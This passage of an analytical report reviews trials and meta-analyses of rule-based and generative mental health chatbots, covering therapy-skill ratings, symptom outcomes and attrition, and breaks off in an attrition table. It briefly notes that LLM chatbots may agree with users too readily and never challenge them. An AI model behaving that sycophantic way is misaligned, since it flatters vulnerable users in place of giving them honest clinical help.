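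The clinicians mainly criticized the chatbot's clinical reasoning. It did too little to judge whether an activity or reward suited the person, or whether a plan was realistic. Real users would probably expose this weakness more often, because the simulated users agreed to almost everything. The clinicians rated the simulated users' difficulty at only 1.2 out of 6.

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress one 30-minute CBT session each with an LLM chatbot. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that a second model tracked the time and the conversation, and guided the LLM from building a connection to understanding the problem, then to an exercise and a polite ending.

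Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 of 66 points is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot reached that threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

That gap is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it seems. The chatbot did about as well as the therapists in the six most rigorous studies, and half a standard deviation better than those in five studies of medium quality. The overall deficit must therefore come from the other six studies, presumably the weakest, in which therapists scored highest. All of these comparisons are indirect, since the therapists had different clients and raters. Herbener's raters also knew they were judging a chatbot.

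The scores for individual skills are more informative than the total. The chatbot did better than human therapists at general skills such as expressing empathy and working collaboratively, but worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own conclusions and adapting the technique to them. Such a chatbot might sympathize well with the student who failed an exam and start an exercise on time, but miss that the student is mainly afraid of disappointing their parents. The second model could signal when to start an exercise, but that signal wouldn't identify which exercise the student needs.

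Kuhlmeier's clinicians noticed much the same weakness in a different chatbot. Giving an LLM a session plan seems to make it go through the steps of a treatment, which it often won't do without one, but the plan doesn't give it the judgment to decide how to apply them.

Herbener adds that a scale designed for human therapists may miss faults more typical of LLMs, such as agreeing with users too readily. A chatbot could score well for warmth partly because it never challenges users.

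### The Limbic Layer

Limbic, whose app did no better than a workbook in the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, tries to supply the missing judgment with more software. Limbic's *Our Science* describes this software, the Limbic Layer, as a "clinical brain", a separate AI that works alongside the LLM. It does little while a user is just chatting and is most active during structured therapy sessions.

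Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested the layer in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026). They randomized 227 people to one live text session with a plain LLM (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same LLM with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians who didn't know who or what had conducted each session rated the anonymized transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, essentially the instrument that Herbener's team used.

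According to Limbic's summary, LLMs with the layer scored 43% higher on average than plain ones. On a 66-point scale, that would raise a plain LLM's score from 28, well below the competence threshold, to 40. Clinicians preferred the version with the layer 83% of the time on core criteria such as structure and avoiding harm. The improvement was about the same for all four LLMs, so it doesn't depend on one particular model.

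This is the best evidence that constraint has any benefit. The study assigned participants to versions at random and tested the same LLMs with and without the layer. But the scale rewards session structure and CBT technique, which the layer was built to add. A plain LLM that only offered sympathy for half an hour would lose points, even if the user felt better afterwards.

The layered LLMs also outscored the human therapists on every skill that the clinicians rated. Limbic reports that 74% of "AI-powered sessions" scored higher than the top 10% of human ones, which presumably means that they beat a score only one in ten human sessions reached. The comparison with humans is weaker because there were only six therapists, according to Emora Health, a provider of mental health care for children, and they had to work by text. Typing slows therapists down and keeps them from seeing the client's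 face or hearing their voice, but it doesn't put an LLM at a disadvantage.

Clinicians might also have recognized the LLMs by their style, though Kuta and colleagues cite an experiment in which therapists told human and AI transcripts apart only 54% of the time. Even if clinicians did recognize the LLMs, that couldn't explain why the version with the layer beat the version without it.

The clients rated the layered LLMs and the human therapists about equally, while the clinicians saw a bigger difference between them. Either the study was too small to detect the clients' preference, or clients don't notice the skills that impress a clinician reading a transcript.

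Researchers at Limbic, which sells the layer, ran the study. The ratings were blind, and according to Emora Health, the researchers registered their plan in advance. Both make it harder for the company's interest to affect the scores, but an independent team should still repeat the comparison.

### Recovery in real conversations

Because a single session can't show whether depression lifts, Rollwage and colleagues analyzed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. The users included people in North America who wanted support with their wellbeing and patients of England's health service who were also seeing a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

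These users weren't randomized. As with the guided sessions in the workbook trial, people got more of the layer by choosing structured therapy, and those who chose it may have been more motivated. Limbic calls the pattern a "dose–response relationship", but it is weaker evidence of an effect than it would be if researchers had assigned the doses.

The workbook trial gives better evidence about the layer's effect on symptoms. The app did no better than the workbook, and it presumably used the layer, since Limbic describes the layer as the technology behind everything the company does. This is a good reason not to credit the layer with the 19-point difference in recovery. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit, though, because fewer than a third of the app users tried a guided session, where the layer would have been used most, and no group used a plain LLM.

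### ChatMind, ChatGPT or no chatbot

Kuta and colleagues, a mostly Czech team, did measure symptoms in people randomized to a structured or an ordinary chatbot. They recruited 185 English-speaking adults online, none of them in psychiatric treatment, and 147 gave usable answers at the start. (The paper is unclear on whether the other 38 left before or after randomization.)

For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, in which people spend little time on the causes of a problem and look for a small step that would improve things. ChatMind first asked users about their problem and expectations, then guided them toward such a step. Its developers shaped the underlying model with prompts and what the paper calls "specialized architecture". Another 60 people used ordinary ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

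Both chatbot groups were supposed to have three conversations a week. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. This gave ChatGPT some structure that it wouldn't have had in ordinary use.

The table gives effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers favor the chatbot named first. The Overall Depression Severity and Impairment Scale (ODSIS) also measures how much depression interferes with daily life.

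| Outcome | ChatMind vs. no chatbot | ChatGPT vs. no chatbot | ChatMind vs. ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Depression (ODSIS) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

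PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the group without a chatbot. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on any other outcome, including the second measure of depression.

Even the PHQ-9 result for ChatMind is fragile. Its P value was .046 after correction for the eight planned tests, and it came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would have given about .09. The comparison group was also effectively a waitlist, since its members knew they would get ChatMind after three weeks.

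ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by only 0.2 points on the PHQ-9, but this doesn't establish that structure makes no difference. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. The width of that interval suggests that the true difference would have to be about 3.4 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than either chatbot's advantage over no chatbot. Even if ChatGPT had done nothing and ChatMind had been 2.7 points better, the trial would have missed the difference about four times in ten.

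The trial was this small because the researchers called it a pilot and based their minimum group size on an effect of 1.24. That effect came from a trial in which humans delivered the therapy, and it is larger than any plausible difference between two chatbots.

Missing answers make the result even less certain, and the paper gives conflicting figures for them. In the text, 64% of the ChatMind group, 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of the control group completed the final survey. In a table, dropout is 66% with ChatMind, 47% with ChatGPT and 44% in the control group. The paper's statistical test for uneven dropout matches the table. If the table is right, the ChatMind result may depend on the final scores of only 15 people.

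Fewer people finished all nine sessions with ChatMind (39%) than with ChatGPT (62%). Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's fixed format may have discouraged people, which would be a drawback of constraining the model. But ChatMind also required a promo code, and the researchers tracked its users' sessions through the app, while ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done their conversations.

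Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and had helped develop the app, and some participants came from another app with the same parent company. Researchers without ties to the company analyzed the data, which are public. ChatMind performed about as well as a free, general-purpose product, a result the company is unlikely to have wanted.

### Rated skill and recovery

The Rollwage and Kuta results are compatible. Structure may improve an LLM's therapy skills and thereby relieve symptoms, but the ChatMind trial may have been too small to detect that relief. ChatMind's fixed sequence of steps may also work less well than Limbic's software, which chooses among treatments. Or the rated skills may matter little to someone with mild symptoms who mainly wants to talk a problem through.

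Herbener told Dolan that therapy's effectiveness is different from visible skill in delivering it, and probably also depends on what people expect and on their relationship with the therapist. ChatGPT might do well in both respects with people who already like it. Kuta's participants viewed AI very favorably from the start.

Researchers have far more evidence about what LLMs write than about how it affects readers. Of the 55 papers in *It’s Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of LLMs in mental health care, only four assessed effects on treatment or its outcomes, and two of those included patients with a diagnosis. Clinicians can rate a transcript in an afternoon, whereas a symptom trial takes months and requires hundreds of participants.

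The obvious next trial would randomize people with depression to the same LLM with or without a layer like Limbic's and compare their PHQ-9 scores after several weeks. Limbic already has both versions from its *Nature Medicine* study.

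## What do pooled analyses say, and why do they disagree?

Few trials compare rule-based and generative chatbots directly, so reviewers have mostly compared them by meta-analysis. They average the effect sizes from the trials of each design, usually giving more weight to the more precise trials. They then compare the averages, but their conclusions seem to conflict.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found larger effects for generative chatbots than for others. In December 2025, Du and colleagues found that rule-based chatbots significantly reduced depression and that LLM-based ones did not. In 2026, Sohn and colleagues pooled more trials than either earlier analysis and found no significant difference between the designs.

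The pooled analyses conflict much less than their abstracts suggest. Each comparison includes only a few trials of generative chatbots, and the reviewers disagree about which chatbots are generative.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled only trials of chatbots that were at least partly generative. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covered people aged roughly 15 to 39. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covered chatbots that deliver CBT. In the table, positive effect sizes favor the chatbot over its control.

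| Review | Studies pooled | Generative chatbots | Result by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 15 | 3 at most | Larger effects for generative |
| Du and colleagues | 15 | 6 studies, 3 of them on depression | Depression: rule-based 0.27, LLM 0.41; difference not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | All, counting hybrids | Depression: 0.49; no rule-based group |
| Feng and colleagues | 26 | 3 studies, 2 of them on distress | Overall distress: generative highest; depression: retrieval-based strongest |
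| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 8 | Depression: 0.31 for all chatbots; difference not significant |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 2 | Depression: retrieval-based 0.25, generative 0.27; difference not significant |

These six results are not independent, because the reviewers drew on many of the same trials. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, describes three reviews that found a benefit for depression but not for anxiety. Each shared many of its studies with at least one other review.

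The finding by Li and colleagues is the oldest and the least informative about current chatbots. They searched for studies published before May 26, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Sohn and colleagues note that earlier meta-analyses included at most three generative chatbots, and that Li's team found the generative advantage in psychological distress. Li and colleagues also found larger effects for chatbots that used more than text, that ran in mobile or messaging apps, or that served older people or people with symptoms. These features might explain the generative chatbots' advantage if the few in the analysis shared some of them.

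### Du's result, step by step

For depression, Du and colleagues report an effect of 0.27 for rule-based chatbots (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51) and 0.41 for LLM chatbots (−0.73 to 1.55). The LLM estimate is larger, but its interval is almost five times as wide and includes zero, so it isn't statistically significant.

The width of the confidence interval comes mainly from the number of studies, which was eight for rule-based chatbots and three for LLM chatbots. The interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiplier times the standard error, which measures how far chance could move the estimate. With many studies, the multiplier is 1.96. With few, it is larger, because it is hard to judge from a few results how much results vary in general. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for judging that variation.

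Du and colleagues don't print the degrees of freedom for this result, but their P value (.17) and interval together imply about 1.2. That makes the multiplier about 8.7 and the standard error about 0.131:

Interval with 1.2 degrees of freedom = 0.407 ± 8.7 × 0.131 ≈ −0.73 to 1.55

Interval with the usual multiplier = 0.407 ± 1.96 × 0.131 ≈ 0.15 to 0.66

With the usual multiplier, the same estimate would have counted as a clear benefit. The wide interval is still more appropriate, because three studies can't show how much LLM chatbots differ from one another. (Zhang and colleagues wanted more than four degrees of freedom before they would test what makes a chatbot effective.) But the interval isn't evidence that LLM chatbots failed. It shows only how little three studies can establish, since it includes both 1.55, a larger effect than almost any treatment for depression achieves, and −0.73,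 which would mean that the chatbots made people much worse.

The standard errors were similar, about 0.10 for rule-based chatbots and 0.13 for LLM chatbots, so most of the difference between "significant" and "not significant" comes from the multiplier.

### Why one significant result doesn't show a difference

Two apps can have the same estimated effect even when only one of the effects is statistically significant. For example, if both estimates are 0.30, an app tested in many trials might have a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50, while an app tested in fewer trials might have one from −0.09 to 0.69. Only the first effect is significant, because only its interval excludes zero.

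Reviewers have to test the difference between two designs directly to find out whether they differ, as Du and colleagues did. The effect of rule-based chatbots on depression was 0.095 lower than that of LLM chatbots, with an interval of −0.754 to 0.565. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, LLM chatbots could be from 3.8 points better to 2.8 points worse. For anxiety, the effect of rule-based chatbots was 0.525 lower, with an interval of −1.311 to 0.26. Neither result supports preferring one design over the other.

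Du and colleagues are wrong to call the difference "not practically significant". Their interval doesn't rule out a gap of 2.5 points on the PHQ-9 (half a standard deviation) in either direction, and a gap that large would matter in practice. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more accurately that it is premature to call one technology superior.

Du and colleagues make a similar mistake about control groups. Rule-based chatbots reduced depression significantly more than no treatment did (0.29, P = .047), but not significantly more than self-help books (0.24, P = .40). They conclude that rule-based chatbots work mainly through structured interaction rather than by conveying information. But the two effects are nearly the same, and the comparison with books is very imprecise, with an interval from −0.98 to 1.45.

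Feng and colleagues come close to repeating the error when they describe retrieval-based chatbots as "consistent and reliable" and generative ones as inconclusive. Many more trials had tested retrieval-based chatbots, so their average effect was bound to be estimated more precisely. This difference in precision is little help in deciding which chatbot a depressed student should use.

### Which studies went in

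Du's depression analysis includes three LLM chatbots, and Therabot is the only one a reader would expect from the earlier sections of this report. The second study compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline among parents in Hong Kong, and Zhang and colleagues report that dropout differed by 34 percentage points between the groups. The third gave ChatGPT to older people, and Zhang and colleagues list it as having 12 participants and no randomization.

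The anxiety analysis includes five LLM studies, but three of them did not test therapy. In those three, ChatGPT prepared patients for anesthesia, a chatbot explained surgery for urinary stones, and another chatbot helped mothers breastfeed. The two surgical studies and the Hong Kong trial compared the chatbot with human staff, and their average effect was 0.95, the highest for any type of control. Good answers about an operation may well calm patients beforehand, but this has little to do with treating an anxiety disorder. The large estimate of 0.71 for LLM chatbots on anxiety is therefore poor evidence about therapy chatbots.

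Zhang's review has the same problem. Its 14 trials include two in which students practiced speaking English and two in which patients learned about surgery or anesthesia. Zhang and colleagues found that "social-oriented" chatbots, which mainly offer company or emotional support, had larger effects than "task-oriented" ones. But because their definition counts both a CBT exercise and an English lesson as tasks, the finding doesn't show that emotional support relieves depression better than CBT does.

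Omitting just two trials can also change a pooled result. Du's analysis leaves out two of the largest trials of LLM chatbots: the Limbic Care trial, in which the app tied with a workbook, and the Douyin trial, in which the effect on depression was about 0.1. Adding them to Du's three studies and weighting all five equally would lower the average effect from 0.41 to about 0.26, almost the same as the 0.27 for rule-based chatbots. This calculation is crude because a workbook is a stronger control than a waitlist and the Douyin trial had serious flaws.

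The choice of studies affects the rule-based average too. Du and colleagues searched only for studies from 2020 onward, so they left out the first Woebot and Tess trials, which reported some of the larger effects. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports an effect of 0.59 on depression for rule-based chatbots in 13 studies, more than twice Du's estimate, and no significant difference between chatbot types (P = .64). The two reviews' estimates for rule-based chatbots differ by more than the two designs differ in either review.

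### How equal designs can get unequal averages

Participants in each trial were randomly assigned to the chatbot or a control group, but the choice between a generative and a rule-based chatbot was not randomized across trials. Trials of the two designs therefore also differ in year, country, severity of symptoms, control group and length. Any of these differences can confound the comparison by producing a gap between the averages.

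Symptom severity is the clearest case. For depression, Sohn and colleagues found an average effect of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in subclinical samples (people with some symptoms but no diagnosis) and 0.07 in nonclinical samples. Suppose these figures apply equally to two designs, A and B, and researchers have run ten trials of each.

| Invented example | Clinical trials (effect 0.64) | Subclinical trials (0.34) | Nonclinical trials (0.07) | Average effect |
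|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Design B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |

Both designs work equally well for any given kind of person, but design A appears more than twice as effective because researchers tested design B mostly on people with little room to improve.

The trials in Sohn's review are also unevenly spread across severity levels. Of the eight generative trials, one was clinical, two were subclinical and five were nonclinical. Of the 31 retrieval-based trials, nine were clinical, 12 subclinical and ten nonclinical. If only severity affected the results, these mixes would produce average effects of about 0.21 for generative chatbots and 0.34 for retrieval-based ones, so generative chatbots would appear worse by 0.13 even if the two designs worked equally well. The lack of a significant difference in Sohn's review could therefore hide a modest advantage for generative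 chatbots, unless some other difference between the trials favored them.

Sohn and colleagues warn that the differences by severity may be partly an illusion, because people with extreme scores tend to drift back toward the average regardless of treatment. This is a good reason to distrust improvement within a single group, but a weaker objection here, because effect sizes compare the chatbot and control groups, and randomization should give both the same drift. A better explanation seems to be that people with few symptoms have little room to improve.

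In Yuan's review, effects on depression were larger among young adults (0.58) than among middle-aged people (0.17), and larger when the control group was given books (0.53) than when it was put on a waitlist (0.19). Yuan and colleagues discuss age and control group separately, but all four trials with young adults used books as the control, and only one other trial did. The two comparisons therefore largely overlap, and the ten trials can't show whether youth, books or something else was responsible for the larger effects.

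With more trials, reviewers could adjust for several such differences at once. Eight generative trials are far too few for that.

Trials that randomized people between chatbot designs give the most direct evidence on which design works better, but several reviews excluded them. Feng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left out trials in which the control group also used a chatbot, and Yuan and colleagues required controls without AI chatbots. Zhang's team dropped the positive psychology experiments with retrieval-based and GPT chatbots for this reason. Excluding such trials makes sense for measuring whether chatbots work at all.

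### One chatbot, several labels

Reviewers also put the same chatbots in different groups:

| Chatbot | Du and colleagues | Sohn and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoE | Rule-based | Retrieval-based | Generative | Generative |
| XiaoNan | Rule-based | Generative | Not included | Retrieval-based |
| Emohaa | Rule-based | Both; counted as generative | Hybrid | Generative |

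Emohaa is hard to classify because it has both a rule-based and a generative chatbot, and Feng and colleagues list it under both types. Yuan and colleagues count all 142 people who used Emohaa as users of a generative chatbot, although 72 of them had only the rule-based one. The exercises that Yuan and colleagues list as Emohaa's treatment, on automatic thoughts and expressive writing, also belong to the rule-based chatbot.

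Emohaa and XiaoE are the only chatbots in Yuan's generative group. The similar results of 0.27 and 0.25 therefore come from comparing retrieval-based chatbots with a group in which many people never used a generative chatbot and nobody used a current LLM.

If Yuan and colleagues had classified XiaoNan as generative, as Sohn's team did, the difference between generative and retrieval-based chatbots would have grown from 0.02 to 0.16, though it would still not have been significant. XiaoNan had an effect of 0.95, the largest for any single trial that Yuan and colleagues report separately. Reclassifying it would have lowered the effect for retrieval-based chatbots to about 0.21. The generative group would have consisted of the three Chinese trials, for which they report an effect of 0.37, so it would have been impossible to tell whether the design or the country explained the difference.

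Yuan and colleagues report an overall effect of 0.40, well above the effects for both groups that make it up. That can't happen if all three averages use the same weights. They appear to have given large trials much more weight in the group averages than in the overall one, which would also make the group intervals too narrow.

Some chatbots in the generative groups have little in common with ChatGPT. Elomia, tested in a 2021 trial in Ukraine, used RoBERTa, according to Zhang and colleagues. RoBERTa is a language model built to analyze text rather than write replies. Philobot combined a similar model, BERT, with stored replies and decision trees. Sohn and colleagues count both as generative. Only four of the eight trials in their generative group appeared in 2025, and the other four tested Elomia, Philobot, XiaoNan and Emohaa.

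This matters most for Feng's finding that generative chatbots had the largest effect on overall distress. Only two generative trials contributed to that finding, those of Elomia and Emohaa. The Elomia result was extreme, and in the separate analysis of negative mood, removing it eliminated all measurable variation among the remaining results. A large effect that depends on Elomia is not a reason to expect a large effect from a 2026 LLM.

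The reviews even classify the severity of the same participants differently. Sohn and colleagues class the 192 new mothers in a Woebot trial as nonclinical, while Yuan and colleagues call them clinically diagnosed. Sohn's review classes health workers in Malawi as nonclinical, and Yuan's classes them as subclinical. Sohn's team found that severity made a significant difference (P = .001), and Yuan's team found that it did not (P = .67). The number of trials probably explains much of that disagreement, but the inconsistent labels likely added to it.

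### What an average leaves out

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, but someone choosing a chatbot needs to know how much the effect varies from one chatbot to the next. For that, reviewers can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall.

Zhang and colleagues report an average effect of 0.30 for generative chatbots across all outcomes, with a confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.59 and a prediction interval of −0.85 to 1.67. Yuan's prediction interval for depression is −0.30 to 1.09. These prediction intervals mean that a new chatbot could be very helpful, useless or somewhat harmful, and the slightly positive average hardly helps to predict which.

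*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a review of 11 trials, shows how much one trial can contribute to this variation. Differences between trials, rather than chance, accounted for 87% of the variation in results, but only 60% when the 2017 Woebot trial was left out. The Woebot trial reported an effect of 0.44, close to the review's average of 0.46, so removing it should have changed very little. The reviewers may have entered a much larger effect for Woebot, for example by confusing a standard error with a standard deviation, a common mistake that can make an effect look several times its real size.

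The same review reports a P value of .01 for its average effect, but a confidence interval of −0.10 to 1.02. With that P value, the interval should exclude zero. The review presumably applied a small-sample correction to the interval and not to the P value. If so, whether chatbots appear to work depends, as in Du's analysis, on a technical choice that few readers will notice.

### Risk of bias

Pooling trials doesn't correct their flaws. If people report feeling better because they expected the chatbot to help, averaging 39 such trials gives a precise estimate that still includes the effect of that expectation. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of 39 trials at high risk of bias, and Feng and colleagues rated 25 of 31 that way. Zhang and colleagues rated five of 14 at high risk, nine as raising "some concerns", and none at low risk.

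Du and colleagues used the same rating tool for their randomized trials but rated them much more favorably. They judged the risk of bias from outcome measurement to be low because the trials used validated questionnaires, whereas Sohn and colleagues marked trials down most often in that category. Sohn and colleagues' judgment is more convincing, because a good questionnaire doesn't make up for a lack of blinding.

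Ratings can also be inconsistent within a single review. Zhang and colleagues rate the XiaoE trial at low risk of bias from missing data, then warn in their discussion that its dropout differed by 24 percentage points between groups.

Bias would matter less for the comparison of designs if it inflated both averages equally, but it may not. If LLMs raise users' expectations more than older apps do, as Druart and colleagues suspect, waitlist trials would favor the generative design. But a larger share of the rule-based trials may date from a time when any chatbot that seemed to listen was remarkable, which could favor the rule-based design.

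Du's paper lists a company, Beijing Yuxin Technology, as its first affiliation, alongside Beijing Forestry University. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents* also lists a company, Lingxin AI, among universities. A firm that sells chatbots would have an interest in how a review sorts and pools them. However, Du's results are not obvious advertising for either design, and readers can see the weaknesses in the analysis from the published numbers.

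### Trials that nobody published

Small trials with disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished. If that happens often, published small trials will show larger effects than large ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern, but it can't prove that trials are missing, because small trials may show larger effects for other reasons, such as recruiting people with worse symptoms.

For depression, the test found the pattern in the reviews by Sohn (P = .002), Feng (P = .02) and Yuan (P = .03). Feng's and Yuan's teams then used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many trials are missing and adds them back, and it added none. Yuan's team rightly warns that this doesn't rule out publication bias.

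Du and colleagues conclude that publication bias had a negligible effect on their results, partly because, they argue, it would take 920 unpublished studies with no effect to overturn the findings. That number can't be right for every finding, because their overall effect on anxiety was not significant to begin with (P = .07) and so would take no unpublished studies to overturn.

Zhang and colleagues report that trials with significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to enter their analysis. Correcting for this should have lowered the average effect, but their correction raised it from 0.41 to 0.54. They may have read the model's weights backwards, in which case their analysis gives no sign that favorable results were overrepresented.

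Missing trials distort an average more when it includes few studies. Suppose researchers had left one trial of each design unpublished, both trials had found no effect on depression, and every study counted equally. Adding them to Du's analysis would lower the LLM average from 0.41 to 0.31 and the rule-based average from 0.27 to 0.24, halving the gap between the designs.

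## Do people stay longer with a generative chatbot?

The trials so far don't show that people stay longer with a generative chatbot than with a rule-based one, and some give reasons to doubt that staying longer is always good. Woebot Health expected LLMs to help mainly by keeping people engaged. That seems natural, because users of rule-based chatbots have long complained about loops and stock phrases, and a generative chatbot can answer what they actually wrote.

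### Leaving the trial and leaving the chatbot

Paying participants to complete questionnaires can keep attrition low even when most of them stop using the chatbot. Suppose researchers pay 100 people $20 each for a final questionnaire. By week four, only 15 still open the chatbot, but 95 fill in the questionnaire for the money. Attrition is 5%, although 85% of the users have quit. Use of Limbic's app fell in much the same way in a trial that paid only for surveys.

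Low attrition makes a trial more trustworthy, but it is no sign that people liked the chatbot.

Evidence is mixed on whether paying participants keeps them in a trial. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) pooled 41 randomized trials in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*. In trials of up to eight weeks, 17% of chatbot users dropped out when the trial offered rewards and 20% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier review of smartphone programs had found lower attrition with payment.

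### What the pooled figures count

Jabir and colleagues counted people as dropouts if they didn't complete the assessment at the end of treatment. On average, 22% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out. The rate was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Dropout ranged from zero in some trials to 71% in one, so the average is a poor predictor of dropout in any single trial.

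In the shorter trials, rule-based chatbots lost 22% of their users and "AI-enhanced" ones lost 13%, but the difference was not significant (P = .42). In the longer trials, the "AI-enhanced" chatbots lost a larger share. The comparison also has little bearing on today's generative chatbots, because the reviewers searched the literature in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and counted any chatbot with language processing as "AI-enhanced", such as a rule-based one with a text classifier.

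Du and colleagues did include LLM studies. Average dropout was 15% across their 15 studies and 12% in the six with LLMs, which they take as a sign that LLM users keep talking out of their own motivation. They give no figure for rule-based chatbots, but if every study counts equally, it follows from the other two:

Rule-based average = (15 × 15% − 6 × 12%) / 9 = 17%

One of the 15 studies lost 72% of its participants. It was almost certainly a rule-based study, because a loss that large in any of the six LLM studies would put their average at 12% or more, which is higher than the reported figure. The other eight rule-based studies lost about 10% on average, slightly less than the LLM studies, so the apparent advantage of LLMs comes from this one trial.

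The LLM studies also had conditions that made it easier to keep participants. In three of them, health care staff delivered the program directly. Two of those three programs prepared patients for anesthesia or surgery, and patients waiting for an operation are unlikely to drop out because the chatbot is dull.

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a review of 29 trials by Gong and colleagues, also found average attrition of 22%. The reviewers count attrition as one measure of engagement, and they infer "a strong user willingness to interact" with the chatbots because 27 of the 29 trials lost fewer than half their participants. As the payment example shows, low attrition doesn't imply that users were willing to interact with the chatbot.

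The figures on actual use are more informative and less favorable. On average, people used the chatbots on about 13 days out of 28 and exchanged 494 messages. The share who completed the program ranged from 2.8% to 94%. Each average covers only the trials that reported that measure, sometimes as few as two.

Users mostly liked the chatbots. Overall satisfaction averaged 3.7 out of 5 in five trials, and in four trials between 71% and 88% of users were inclined to recommend the chatbot. These ratings are probably too high, since researchers usually collect them at the end, after the people who disliked the chatbot most have dropped out. Users commonly complained about repetition, impersonal conversation, misunderstood replies and technical faults. Gong and colleagues link very high dropout in one Argentinian trial to inaccurate or irrelevant replies.

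An LLM might well fix some of this, and the reviewers recommend moving toward LLMs to sustain engagement. But they base that recommendation on complaints about older chatbots, and they have no data showing that people stay longer with newer ones. They don't break down engagement by design, and they list the absence of trials of modern LLM chatbots as a limitation, which isn't quite right because the Limbic Care trial is among their 29.

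### Warmth, feedback and frequent contact

*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* examines whether the style of the conversation matters more than the technology behind it. The review pooled 11 trials and defined adherence as completing the program. The odds of completing it were 1.22 times as high with a chatbot as in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 2.62, so chatbots may have made people either more or less likely to finish.

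Adherence didn't differ significantly between rule-based chatbots (pooled ratio 0.95) and chatbots that used older kinds of language processing (1.87). The reviewers left LLM chatbots out of this comparison because everyone in one trial's chatbot group had completed it, which made the pooled ratio implausibly large. Their conclusion that chatbot type doesn't predict adherence therefore isn't based on any data from LLM chatbots.

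The trial with perfect completion appears to be the one that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline in Hong Kong. The review lists 62 chatbot users and 41 hotline users at both the start and the end. But Zhang and colleagues report a 34-point difference in dropout for this trial. Since 41 is 34% less than 62, the hotline group probably also started with 62 people and lost 21.

Two reviewers then scored each chatbot from 1 to 5 on six features, based on the published descriptions. Three features were associated with higher adherence. The figures are the odds of completing in the chatbot group divided by the odds in the control group.

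| Feature | Chatbots with high scores | Chatbots with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | 3.03 | 0.87 |
| Structured feedback | 4.62 | 0.90 |
| Frequent contact | 4.18 | 0.75 |

All three ratios for high-scoring chatbots were statistically significant, but they are weak evidence about design. The result for feedback comes largely from two trials, of Woebot in 2017 and XiaoE, in which about 10% of the chatbot group and a third of the control group dropped out. Woebot's control group had only an e-book, so the ratio could be just as high because people got bored with the e-book, even if Woebot's feedback kept nobody in the trial. The features associated with adherence were also not reliably associated with larger improvements in depression.

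The review's abstract gives P = .01 for depression beside a confidence interval that includes zero. According to the full text, the effect lost significance after a more conservative adjustment for the small number of trials. The P value was apparently left over from the unadjusted analysis, and the adjusted value would be about .10. The full text also confirms that the reviewers entered an effect of 3.30 for the 2017 Woebot trial, more than seven times the 0.44 originally reported.

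### Attrition in each group

The table shows attrition in the main trials that report usable figures. For the first seven chatbots, the percentages are based on the numbers of people randomized and analyzed, as reported in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*. MISHA is a coaching chatbot for Swiss university students.

| Chatbot | Design | Control | Attrition with chatbot | Attrition in control group |
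|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot (2017) | Rule-based | Active | 9% | 31% |
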